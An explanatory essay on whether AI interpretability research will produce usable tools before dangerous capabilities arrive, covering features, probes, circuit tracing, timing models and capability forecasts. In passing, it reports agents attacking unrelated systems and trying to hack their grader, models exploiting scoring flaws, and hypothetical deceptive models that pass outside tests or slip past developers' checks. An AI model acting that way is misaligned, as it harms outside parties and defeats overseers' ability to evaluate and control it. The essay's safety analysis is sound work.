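# Deadline risk in AI interpretability research: what understanding is worth if capabilities arrive first

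## Interpretability as insurance, and the race with capabilities

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations. Most of it now concerns large language models, such as those behind Anthropic's Claude, which learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text. Companies increasingly run these models as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Many researchers defend interpretability as a safety measure, arguing that methods for reading a model's internals should be ready by the time models become dangerous. Deadline risk is the possibility that these methods arrive too late because models gain capabilities faster than researchers learn how they work.

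### Why a trained network is hard to read

Programmers write the instructions that an ordinary program follows, but nobody writes the instructions of a language model. Developers choose an architecture, training data and a training procedure, and the procedure then adjusts billions of numbers in small steps until the model predicts well. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei compares this to growing a plant, where the grower supplies water, sunlight and a trellis but does not choose the exact shape. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which has worked on interpretability since its founding.

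The developer of a model can look up all of those numbers and can also record the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing a particular input. But the numbers carry no labels, and the single neuron, the obvious unit to study, rarely stands for any one thing. Researchers did find neurons for cars and for wheels in image models, and could see that the car neuron drew on wheel neurons responding to the lower part of the picture. In language models, however, most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

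Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept. Suppose a layer of a network had only three neurons, and any mention of Texas raised the first by two units and lowered the third by one. The pattern (2, 0, −1) would be a Texas direction, although no single neuron meant Texas. Real layers have thousands of neurons, and nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for. Researchers often search with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to split activations into many features, few of them active at once. It learns to rebuild the original activations from its features, and training penalizes it for the features it switches on, which pushes it towards giving each recurring pattern its own feature. Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei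 thinks that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts.

A probe is a simpler tool. It is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one property, such as deception. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without the property, and the probe learns how much weight to give each activation. A good probe can alert researchers to the property, but it doesn't explain how the model came to have it. Steering changes what a model does by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

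### One circuit, from Dallas to Austin

Features become more informative once researchers can see how they affect one another. A circuit is a group of connected features that perform a task together. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known small example. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might work out the state first and then the capital.

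To find out, the team built a stand-in for the model that was easier to interpret, replacing many of the neurons with 30 million features learned by a relative of the sparse autoencoder. They then traced which features activated which others as the model produced its answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate features that promote the word "Austin". The model also used a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that skipped the Texas step.

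The stand-in only approximates the real model, so the traced circuit was a hypothesis, which the team tested by intervening in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave words that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a matching sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This result is hard to explain unless the model's answer passes through an intermediate step that represents the state.

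That is strong evidence, but about a very small question. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from the successes. They wrote that even in those cases, their findings cover a small fraction of what the model is doing. The method also takes as given, and so does not explain, the attention patterns that govern how information moves from one word to another. Finding out whether a model would deceive its developer is much harder than finding out how it gets from Dallas to Austin, partly because nobody knows beforehand what the circuit for deception should look like.

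### The insurance defence and the objection to it

Such work is still worth funding because a model that deceives people may also behave well whenever it is tested from the outside. Amodei likens relying on outward behaviour to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which can yield something but is plainly unreliable. Examining the model's internals could provide a separate check. The long-run aim is a kind of brain scan that would, with high probability, reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, along with many other faults. Developers would repeat the scan after each attempt to fix a fault. Amodei adds that developers should be very hesitant to train a model against the scan's results, so that the check stays independent, just as a teacher does not drill pupils on the final exam questions.

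Interpretability research works like insurance. Researchers spend time and computing power now, on models that mostly do not need it, to prepare for when a developer has a model capable of serious harm and must decide whether to keep training it or release it. The research can be justified without certainty that models will turn out deceitful. In 2025, Amodei sympathized both with people who found the theoretical case for power-seeking AI compelling and with people who found it laughable, and still wanted the research done. But the work has to start early, because a developer that waits until a worrying model finishes training will not have time for a decade of research.

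Supporters of interpretability as insurance disagree about how much protection it offers. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a post written in reply to Amodei's essay, describes a common and ambitious view that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards on powerful systems. The post's author used to hold that view and now rejects it, but still thinks the research is worthwhile. A reply to another sceptical post, *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, makes a looser case that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand, so it is a mistake to demand a worked-out use in advance. This has some merit as a description of science, but it gives no indication of when the breakthroughs would come, so it does little to answer the objection that capabilities may arrive first.

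The objection to treating interpretability research as insurance is that its results may come too late to prevent the harm. A fire insurer's payment is useful after the fire, but interpretability can only help prevent harm. This makes it more like a flood wall, which can't protect a town from a flood if it is finished a week later. The payoff date is the date on which an interpretability method becomes reliable enough to change a training or release decision. The deadline is the date after which a result can no longer prevent the harm it was meant to prevent. If the payoff date falls after the deadline, the method can't help prevent that harm, however good the science is. The objection applies even if interpretability eventually succeeds completely. How much it reduces the value of the research depends on the odds attached to each date.

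### Amodei's race

Amodei's 2025 essay is the standard statement of the problem, and it comes from someone who wants more interpretability research. It describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". Amodei would bet strongly that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, a true "MRI for AI", within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035 counting from April 2025. But AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could, in Amodei's forecast, exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Amodei called it basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

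The two ranges do not overlap, with more than two years between the end of 2027 and the five-year mark. The gap could be smaller, because "as soon as" marks the early end of what Amodei thought possible, and "within" leaves room for the research to finish ahead of schedule. Still, interpretability arrives first only if it is early or capabilities are late. The essay addresses the gap with Anthropic's goal of reaching the point where interpretability can reliably detect most model problems by 2027. A company's goal is weaker evidence than its chief executive's bet, and detecting "most" problems is a lower bar than the full scan, since the problems a method misses may well be the ones a deceptive model hides best. Whether the goal is within reach depends on the pace of research since the essay was published.

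Amodei responds to the gap by calling for more effort on interpretability and for export controls that might give researchers another year or two. He also argues that the race is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because every advance improves researchers' ability to look inside models and diagnose faults. As evidence, he describes an exercise in which one Anthropic team deliberately planted a fault in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, and some of these made productive use of interpretability tools. The exercise shows that partial understanding can help, but not how much, since people planted the faults and not all the successful teams depended on reading the model's internals.

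If partial results count, the timing objection applies most strongly to ambitious interpretability, which aims at full or near-full understanding of a network and may have little to show until late. Pragmatic interpretability uses partial understanding to solve a specific safety problem and is judged by results on measurable tasks, so it can produce useful results along the way. Two leading teams have moved towards the pragmatic approach. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, from a long-term programme of full understanding towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly present needs, such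 as explaining misbehaviour that has already happened, rather than a judgement that full understanding will come too late. Even so, a team with an 18-month horizon is far less exposed to a near-term deadline than one with a ten-year horizon.

### Too late for what?

People who say that interpretability will come too late can mean different deadlines, the most familiar being the release of a dangerous model. A scan that would have stopped the release is worth much less afterwards, though how much less depends on the kind of release. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot take back weights it has published for anyone to download, and users can strip out the guardrails. A model can also do harm before its release. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents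 attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader evaluating their performance. A model like that has to be checked before the first run in which it can reach outside systems.

A different deadline falls when AI takes over AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, warns that if systems become able to build their own successors fully, the ways people secure them, monitor them and shape their behaviour will matter much more. Interpretability researchers need time to adapt their tools to each new model, and they would have less of it if new generations arrived faster and differed more from earlier ones. A flaw that nobody found in one generation could also influence the design of the next. All this could happen inside a company before the public sees any of the models. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic is sounding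 the alarm on the next generation of AI*, estimated that the breakthrough Anthropic warned about was perhaps two years away. By September, Amodei had written that AI's growing ability to build the next generation had drastically sped up progress since roughly the summer, and that, left unchecked, the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. AI might speed up interpretability research as well, so whether interpretability would gain or lose ground overall is an open question.

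Interpretability can also come too late because the developer can no longer act on what it learns. A scan might reveal a problem before launch, and the developer might release the model anyway because a competitor is close behind or too much revenue depends on the launch. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the risk of losing control depends both on how well people can see inside a model and on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Faster research improves only the first. In a footnote to the 2025 essay, Amodei doubted that any slowdown was possible, even among companies in democratic countries, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. Amodei allowed one exception, truly compelling evidence that autonomous AI was dangerous, and named interpretability as the most likely source of it. If that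 is right, an early, incomplete finding could be worth more than a complete one that comes later, because it might persuade people to stop while they still can.

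## How a deadline changes what interpretability is worth

How far a deadline lowers the value of interpretability research depends on when a method is likely to become reliable, when the deadline is likely to fall, and how much harm the method would prevent if it were ready in time. Nobody knows either date, so the calculation uses a probability distribution for each. In the strictest model, a method has no value unless it becomes reliable before the deadline. Its expected value is then its full value multiplied by the probability that it does.

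In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, considers whether there is still time to write another book. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to write it, publish it and reach readers. Ord puts the chance that AI transforms the world within those five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline, even though the deadline might fall next year.

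### The strict case, worked through

Interpretability is harder to judge than the book because its own date is uncertain too. A convenient model of an uncertain wait is the exponential distribution, which assumes that an event has the same chance of happening in every month, however long people have already waited for it. Suppose the average wait is I years for reliable interpretability and D years for the deadline. In any short period, the chance that interpretability arrives is proportional to 1/I and the chance that the deadline falls is proportional to 1/D. The probability that interpretability comes first is its share of the total:

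(1/I) ÷ (1/I + 1/D) = D ÷ (D + I)

If interpretability takes 7.5 years on average, the midpoint of Amodei's 5 to 10, and the deadline is 3 years away on average, the probability that interpretability arrives in time is 3/(3 + 7.5), or about 29%. If the deadline is 10 years away on average, the probability rises to about 57%. These inputs are illustrative, not forecasts.

The 29% is this high, even though the method arrives four and a half years late on average, because exponential waits vary a great deal. With these averages, interpretability has a 33% chance of arriving within three years, and the deadline has an 8% chance of coming after more than seven and a half. Comparing only the two averages would make the research seem worthless, but it has lost about 70% of its value.

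A method with a 29% chance of being ready before the deadline has to prevent about three and a half times as much harm to be worth as much as a safeguard that is certain to be ready. Supporters of ambitious interpretability think it might. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, argues that research exists to make "big bets with big payoffs" and that few results could be more valuable than full understanding. A commenter on the post agrees that full understanding could do more than partial methods, "if we can get it to work in time", and would call a line of research promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. If the work takes exactly ten years and the deadline is three years away on average, the chance of being in time is under 4%, and the method has to prevent about 28 times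 as much harm as the certain safeguard. The post also admits that full understanding might not be possible. If a method has only an even chance of ever working, all of these probabilities halve.

### Research that has to happen in order

The exponential model overstates interpretability's chances of early success. It implies a 12% chance of reaching full reliability within a year, which might be reasonable if the field needed only one lucky idea but is too high if it must solve several problems one after another. The table keeps the average wait for interpretability at 7.5 years and changes only how that wait is divided into stages.

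| How interpretability arrives | In time if the deadline averages 3 years | In time if the deadline averages 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| One breakthrough that could come at any moment | 29% | 57% |
| Three stages in sequence, averaging 2.5 years each | 16% | 51% |
| Exactly 7.5 years from now | 8% | 47% |

If the deadline is near, interpretability will arrive in time only if the research goes faster than expected. That is less likely when the work consists of several stages in sequence, because a quick first stage does not help much if the next one is slow. The stages make little difference when the deadline is distant.

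In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord calls this property serial depth and compares it to a skyscraper, where builders need the structure of one storey before they can start the next. Some interpretability work has serial depth. By Amodei's account, Anthropic worked out the basic mathematics for language models in 2021, but superposition blocked progress until sparse autoencoders produced usable features, and only then could the team trace circuits. Extra staff in 2021 could not have started with the circuits. Other work is easy to divide, such as labelling the features a sparse autoencoder has found, which any number of people or AIs can do at the same time.

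Money and staff speed up parallel work much more than serial work. Suppose reliable interpretability needs four more consecutive stages, each taking at least 18 months, for a minimum of six years. If the deadline is five years away, more money won't get the work done in time. If it is seven years away, waiting two years to begin would make the work at least a year late. This is the best argument for starting early, and it applies mainly to the serial work. Parallel work such as labelling can wait until there is more money or better AI to do it.

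A vast workforce of AI researchers would run into the same limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory trying to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. AI research has similar delays. Parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts, and a million researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work. Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, expects that automation could bring a large one-time jump in how many workers can usefully work at once, because AI workers could share code and experiment logs without years of training. The number would still be finite at any given moment.

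Trammell writes about research that makes AI more capable, so the need to do some work in sequence could delay the deadline as well as interpretability's payoff. Nobody knows how much it would delay either. Trammell calls this a barely studied empirical question, and Ord was less sure of serial depth than of any other factor in the 2014 essay. Ord noted that examples from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most. If interpretability's unavoidable sequence is that short, hiring could close much of the gap.

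### If reliability rises gradually

In the strict case, interpretability has no value before the payoff date and full value after it. Amodei's remark that the race is not all-or-nothing suggests that the value increases more gradually. If so, a method's value depends on the level it has reached when the deadline arrives.

Two hypothetical methods both become fully reliable exactly 7.5 years from now. One is useless until then, and the other improves steadily from zero. If the deadline is three years away on average, the all-or-nothing method has an 8% chance of being ready in time, and the steady one will be, on average, 37% reliable when the deadline arrives. If the deadline is ten years away on average, the figures are 47% and 70%. The completion date is the same in every case, so a forecast of when interpretability will be "solved" leaves out much of what a funder needs to know.

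How people use the method determines whether 37% reliability is worth 37% of the full value. A scan that misses most dangerous models is of little use to a developer who relies on it alone to clear a model for release, and could leave the developer worse off if it creates false confidence. If value rises with the square of reliability, a half-reliable scan is worth a quarter as much as a perfect one, and the steady method keeps only 23% of its full value with the nearer deadline.

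An interpretability method doesn't need to be as reliable if it only supplements other safeguards. *What's the short timeline plan?*, a post by a member of the safety group Apollo Research, covers what an AI company should do if it has only two or three years. It assumes that interpretability will keep improving in that time without a major breakthrough, and gives it a supporting role among several safeguards that are each too weak to rely on alone. If the other checks miss 10% of dangerous models and a probe catches a third of those, just under 7% get through. The gain disappears if the probe fails on the same models as the other checks, as it might with a model that is good at hiding that it is dangerous.

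*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper on when to launch superintelligent AI, models safety research as a whole as reducing the chance that a launch ends in catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. A risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year is about 12% after five years. No single date separates useful research from useless research in this model, but the continuing fall in risk doesn't automatically justify a long wait. The paper counts only the interests of people alive now, many of whom would die while waiting for the medical advances it predicts from superintelligence. With the figures above, the optimal delay in its basic model is about eight months.

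### If the danger continues after the deadline

A late method can also be valuable because some dangers persist. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% every year from the deadline onwards, and interpretability arrives five years late. The chance that no catastrophe has happened by then is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the method would probably arrive while it might still prevent one.

The protection a late method gives depends on how long the danger would have lasted. If the 5% annual risk continued for 20 years, the chance of catastrophe without interpretability would be 64%. A perfect method that was ready at the start would remove all of that risk, while the same method five years late would remove about 42 percentage points, or 65% as much. If the danger lasted ten years, the late method would keep 44% of its value. If it lasted only five, the method would be worth nothing, despite a 77%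 chance of surviving until it arrived. Being late therefore makes a method nearly worthless only when almost all the risk comes before it arrives.

The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* names the two patterns and traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, accumulates as long as the world is exposed to it. A step risk comes from moving into a new state and generally does not depend on how long the move takes. The entry suggests AI as perhaps the clearest step risk. That seems right for a single deceptive system that takes power once it gets past its developer's checks, and in that situation the strict case is a reasonable approximation.

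Other dangers from AI recur. Amodei points out that users can trick a model into revealing dangerous knowledge in a huge number of ways, and hopes that looking inside models might let developers block all such tricks systematically. People try these tricks on public models every day, so a reliable way to block them would be useful whenever it came. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that early AI could raise the yearly risk of engineered pandemics until superintelligence provides defences against them. If so, the years before superintelligence also carry a state risk.

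But a deadline can pass without anyone noticing. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that people should plan around the point of no return, when they can no longer significantly reduce the risk, and that this could come years before an AI system visibly takes control. For example, a company that has handed its research to a deceptive model may keep operating normally for some time. The 77% is therefore too high unless the 5% yearly risk includes the chance of passing such a point unnoticed.

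### When the same progress moves both dates

The formula D ÷ (D + I) also assumes that the two dates are independent, so news of an early deadline would not change estimates of interpretability's progress. They probably aren't independent, because the AI progress that brings the deadline closer also gives interpretability researchers better tools.

Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall in year 3 or year 9, and interpretability is equally likely to become useful in year 6 or year 12. If the dates are independent, interpretability has a 25% chance of arriving in time, because it comes first in only one of the four equally likely combinations, when it becomes useful in year 6 and the deadline falls in year 9. Now suppose that AI progress sets both dates, so that fast progress gives a deadline in year 3 and useful interpretability in year 6, and slow progress gives years 9 and 12. Each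 date has the same odds as before, but interpretability is now always late, because the slow progress that moves the deadline to year 9 also delays interpretability to year 12.

More capable AI could also speed up interpretability research. *What's the short timeline plan?* expresses the hope that the first AI able to replace a top researcher could compress 100 years of human safety research into less than one. Interpretability might then yield results soon after powerful AI arrives, even in the fastest scenarios. This helps only if the deadline falls some time after such a system exists and people can trust the system with the work. To meet a deadline it would otherwise miss, interpretability also needs AI to shorten the time to its results by a larger factor than the time to the deadline. If AI halves both, they arrive in the same order as before.

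### Where an extra year counts most

Finishing a year sooner changes the outcome of the strict case only if the deadline would have fallen during that year. Suppose the payoff is equally likely to come at any time between years 5 and 10. A one-year gain achieves nothing if the deadline is certain to fall within four years, because interpretability would be too late either way, or if the deadline cannot fall before year 10, because interpretability would be in time anyway. But if the deadline is also equally likely to fall at any time between years 5 and 10, independently of the payoff, finishing a year sooner raises the chance of being in time from 50% to 68%.

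Speed is therefore worth most where the two distributions overlap. For independent dates, the chance gained per year of speed-up, when the speed-up is small, is

∫ f(t) g(t) dt

where f(t) is the probability density of the payoff at time t and g(t) is that of the deadline. The product is large only at times when both events are reasonably likely. For two exponential waits the integral comes to 1 ÷ (D + I). With averages of 3 and 7.5 years, a month's gain adds about 0.8 percentage points to the chance of being in time. With averages of 10 and 7.5 years, it adds about 0.5.

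Delaying the deadline by a year has the same effect as getting useful interpretability results a year sooner, since only which comes first matters. Amodei hopes export controls will add a year or two. That could be decisive if interpretability would otherwise miss the deadline by about that much, but not if it would miss by ten years.

Overlap matters less when a method improves gradually. A method that improves steadily over 7.5 years gains about 13 percentage points of reliability from an extra year, wherever the deadline falls before it is finished. A research programme with useful intermediate results can therefore benefit from a delay even when its final goal is far out of reach.

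### Whether to plan for the short race

Some researchers argue that safety work should favour scenarios with early deadlines by more than their probability alone would justify. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of the total work done on it. Doubling the work then adds about the same chance whether people start from 10 researcher-years or 1,000. The value of one extra researcher-year is therefore inversely proportional to the total work done before the deadline. An early deadline leaves less time for others to contribute, so each extra researcher-year adds more.

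Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years, using estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median estimate was that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one. Present-day work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, because people could see more clearly what would help, and the later scenario would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so he estimated that extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one.

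That model ignores how research attracts more research. A second model assumes that raising the total work on a problem by 1% today keeps it 1% higher at every later date. An early deadline then no longer makes each contribution count for more, and the answer depends on probability and how much work each problem has already received. With the median estimates, this model gave 0.66, making work on the later scenario about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one. The individual estimates also varied widely. One contributor thought the later scenario would receive only 1.4 times as much work, and using that figure instead of ten cuts the first model's answer from 3.3 to below 0.5. Cotton-Barratt concluded that the value of work on the two scenarios doesn't differ by orders of magnitude, and that there is a weak case for giving more attention to the early one.

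Both models date from a time when people considered two decades "soon". In a 2014 essay, Ord likewise assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, and advised spending the early part of that period recruiting people and choosing a direction. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, when people would know more about the problem. A deadline a few years away weakens this advice, because recruits need time to train and better-informed researchers may come too late to do the work.

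Forethought offers another argument against prioritizing early scenarios. Preventing an AI takeover is only as valuable as the future it preserves, and Forethought estimates that this future is 30 to 50% better if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if it does so by 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately could plausibly achieve the larger reduction, but doubts that funders could, since large sums take time to spend well. The figures are based on two people's rough guesses, and Forethought concedes that a slightly different model could easily have reversed the ranking.

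The logarithmic rule can fail for interpretability because it assumes that extra work always raises the chance of success. If a method needs at least six years of serial research and the deadline is two years away, an extra researcher adds nothing, however neglected the problem is. Researchers should plan for the scenario in which their work can still succeed, so two who agree on the forecast may be right to plan for different deadlines if their projects differ. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the deadline is two years away and a 60% chance that it is ten. A year of work towards full understanding might raise the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points with the near deadline and by 1 point with the distant one. Weighted by probability, that is 0.04 points against 0.6, so nearly all of its value lies in the slower scenario. A year spent on a deception probe for models already in use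 might add 2 points with the near deadline and only 0.5 with the distant one, because somebody else would probably have built the probe by then. The weighted values are 0.8 and 0.3, so most of the probe's value lies in the faster scenario.

This reasoning could mislead anyone attached to a slow method. Ignoring the near deadline may be sensible for someone working on full understanding, but there is still a 40% chance that the near deadline is the real one, and somebody has to work on that case. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord suggests considering the whole community's portfolio, which should hedge against AI coming early and also include projects that are useful only if it comes late. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance of being too late. Such a portfolio could include ten-year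 interpretability projects, as long as no plan for the next two years relied on them.

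## When the deadline falls, and whether it can be moved

Forecasts published in 2026 put the arrival of dangerous or world-changing AI anywhere between 2027 and 2050. The range is wide partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving, and partly because they are predicting different events. A late date for one event is compatible with an early date for another.

AI that can do catastrophic damage could come first, because it needs only one dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers on a huge scale. A model might have that ability while remaining poor at most jobs. AI that automates AI research needs a wider range of skills, including the judgement to choose promising experiments. AI that beats professionals across all occupations should come last, because it must master even the hardest occupation. If AI had an independent 90% chance of mastering each of ten occupations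 by 2035, it would have only about a 35% chance of mastering all ten by then.

Each event is a deadline for a different use of interpretability. Safety teams may face an even earlier deadline if models' written reasoning no longer shows their plans.

### How METR measures task length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measurements of progress towards these events. It expresses a model's ability as a "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete, where length means the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it exploited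 a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success, which can take this form:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. If h is four hours and k is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

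The four hours in a four-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and have answers that a program can check, while most jobs are messier.

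METR (2026) reported in January that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since the record began in 2019, and every 130.8 days since 2023. By then the best models were becoming too capable for the tasks to measure well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

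*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to figures from The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Progress has been faster than at least one careful forecast. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median guess of 24 hours for the best horizon at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Models reached a work week, or about 40 hours, a month before the end of the year, though on a different set of tasks.

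If the trend continues, models will be able to do tasks that take a person a working year (about 2,000 hours, or 50 work weeks) after 5.6 more doublings. That would happen around July 2028 at 3.6 months per doubling, or in late 2029 at the slower rate of 196.5 days. Neither date is a deadline by itself, because nobody knows what length of task a model must handle before it becomes dangerous.

### How far to trust the trend

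The estimated growth rate is more robust than the estimate of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human testers were systematically fast or slow, but that is only 1.2 doublings. At the current rate, it would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months. A bigger worry is that METR might have used stronger testers on the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data.

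Another problem is that METR's method assumes every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the method overstates the progress of models that were moving through the lower range. There is less reason to doubt the growth after models passed 30 minutes, because above that point Fithian found something close to the relationship METR assumes.

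A much larger correction comes from internal data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these data with horizons extrapolated from models' scores on a general capability index. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's data imply about 12 minutes.

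Even a 33-fold overstatement would delay the deadline by only about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate, provided real-world ability grows as fast as the benchmark. Naam denies that it does. OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted, and if that continued, a deadline in 2028 could slip by many years. But that record covers only a few months, and Anthropic, which may be ahead, has released no comparably detailed data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress there was about twice as fast as before, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

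On METR's newer tasks, models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers have made the fastest gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and reward the model for getting it right. They have no such check for the choice of a new research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

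AI's poor philosophical judgement probably delays some deadlines more than others. Automating AI research depends heavily on judgement, so METR's trend on checkable tasks may make it look closer than it is. Breaking into a computer system is a checkable task, because the attempt either works or fails. The trend is therefore a better guide to when AI could do serious damage through hacking, and poor philosophical judgement offers little protection against that damage.

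### The forecasts side by side

The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which polls experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of prediction. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives their answers from April and May on when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

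Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who covers AI, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel instead expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

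Some of the nearest dates come from extrapolating AI's growing contribution to AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the speed-up compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human help, could be less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

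Amodei's date is just as near but concerns a narrower event. In September 2026, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The swarm would be more capable than the one that attacked outside systems in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, but no more misaligned.

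| Forecaster | Event | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
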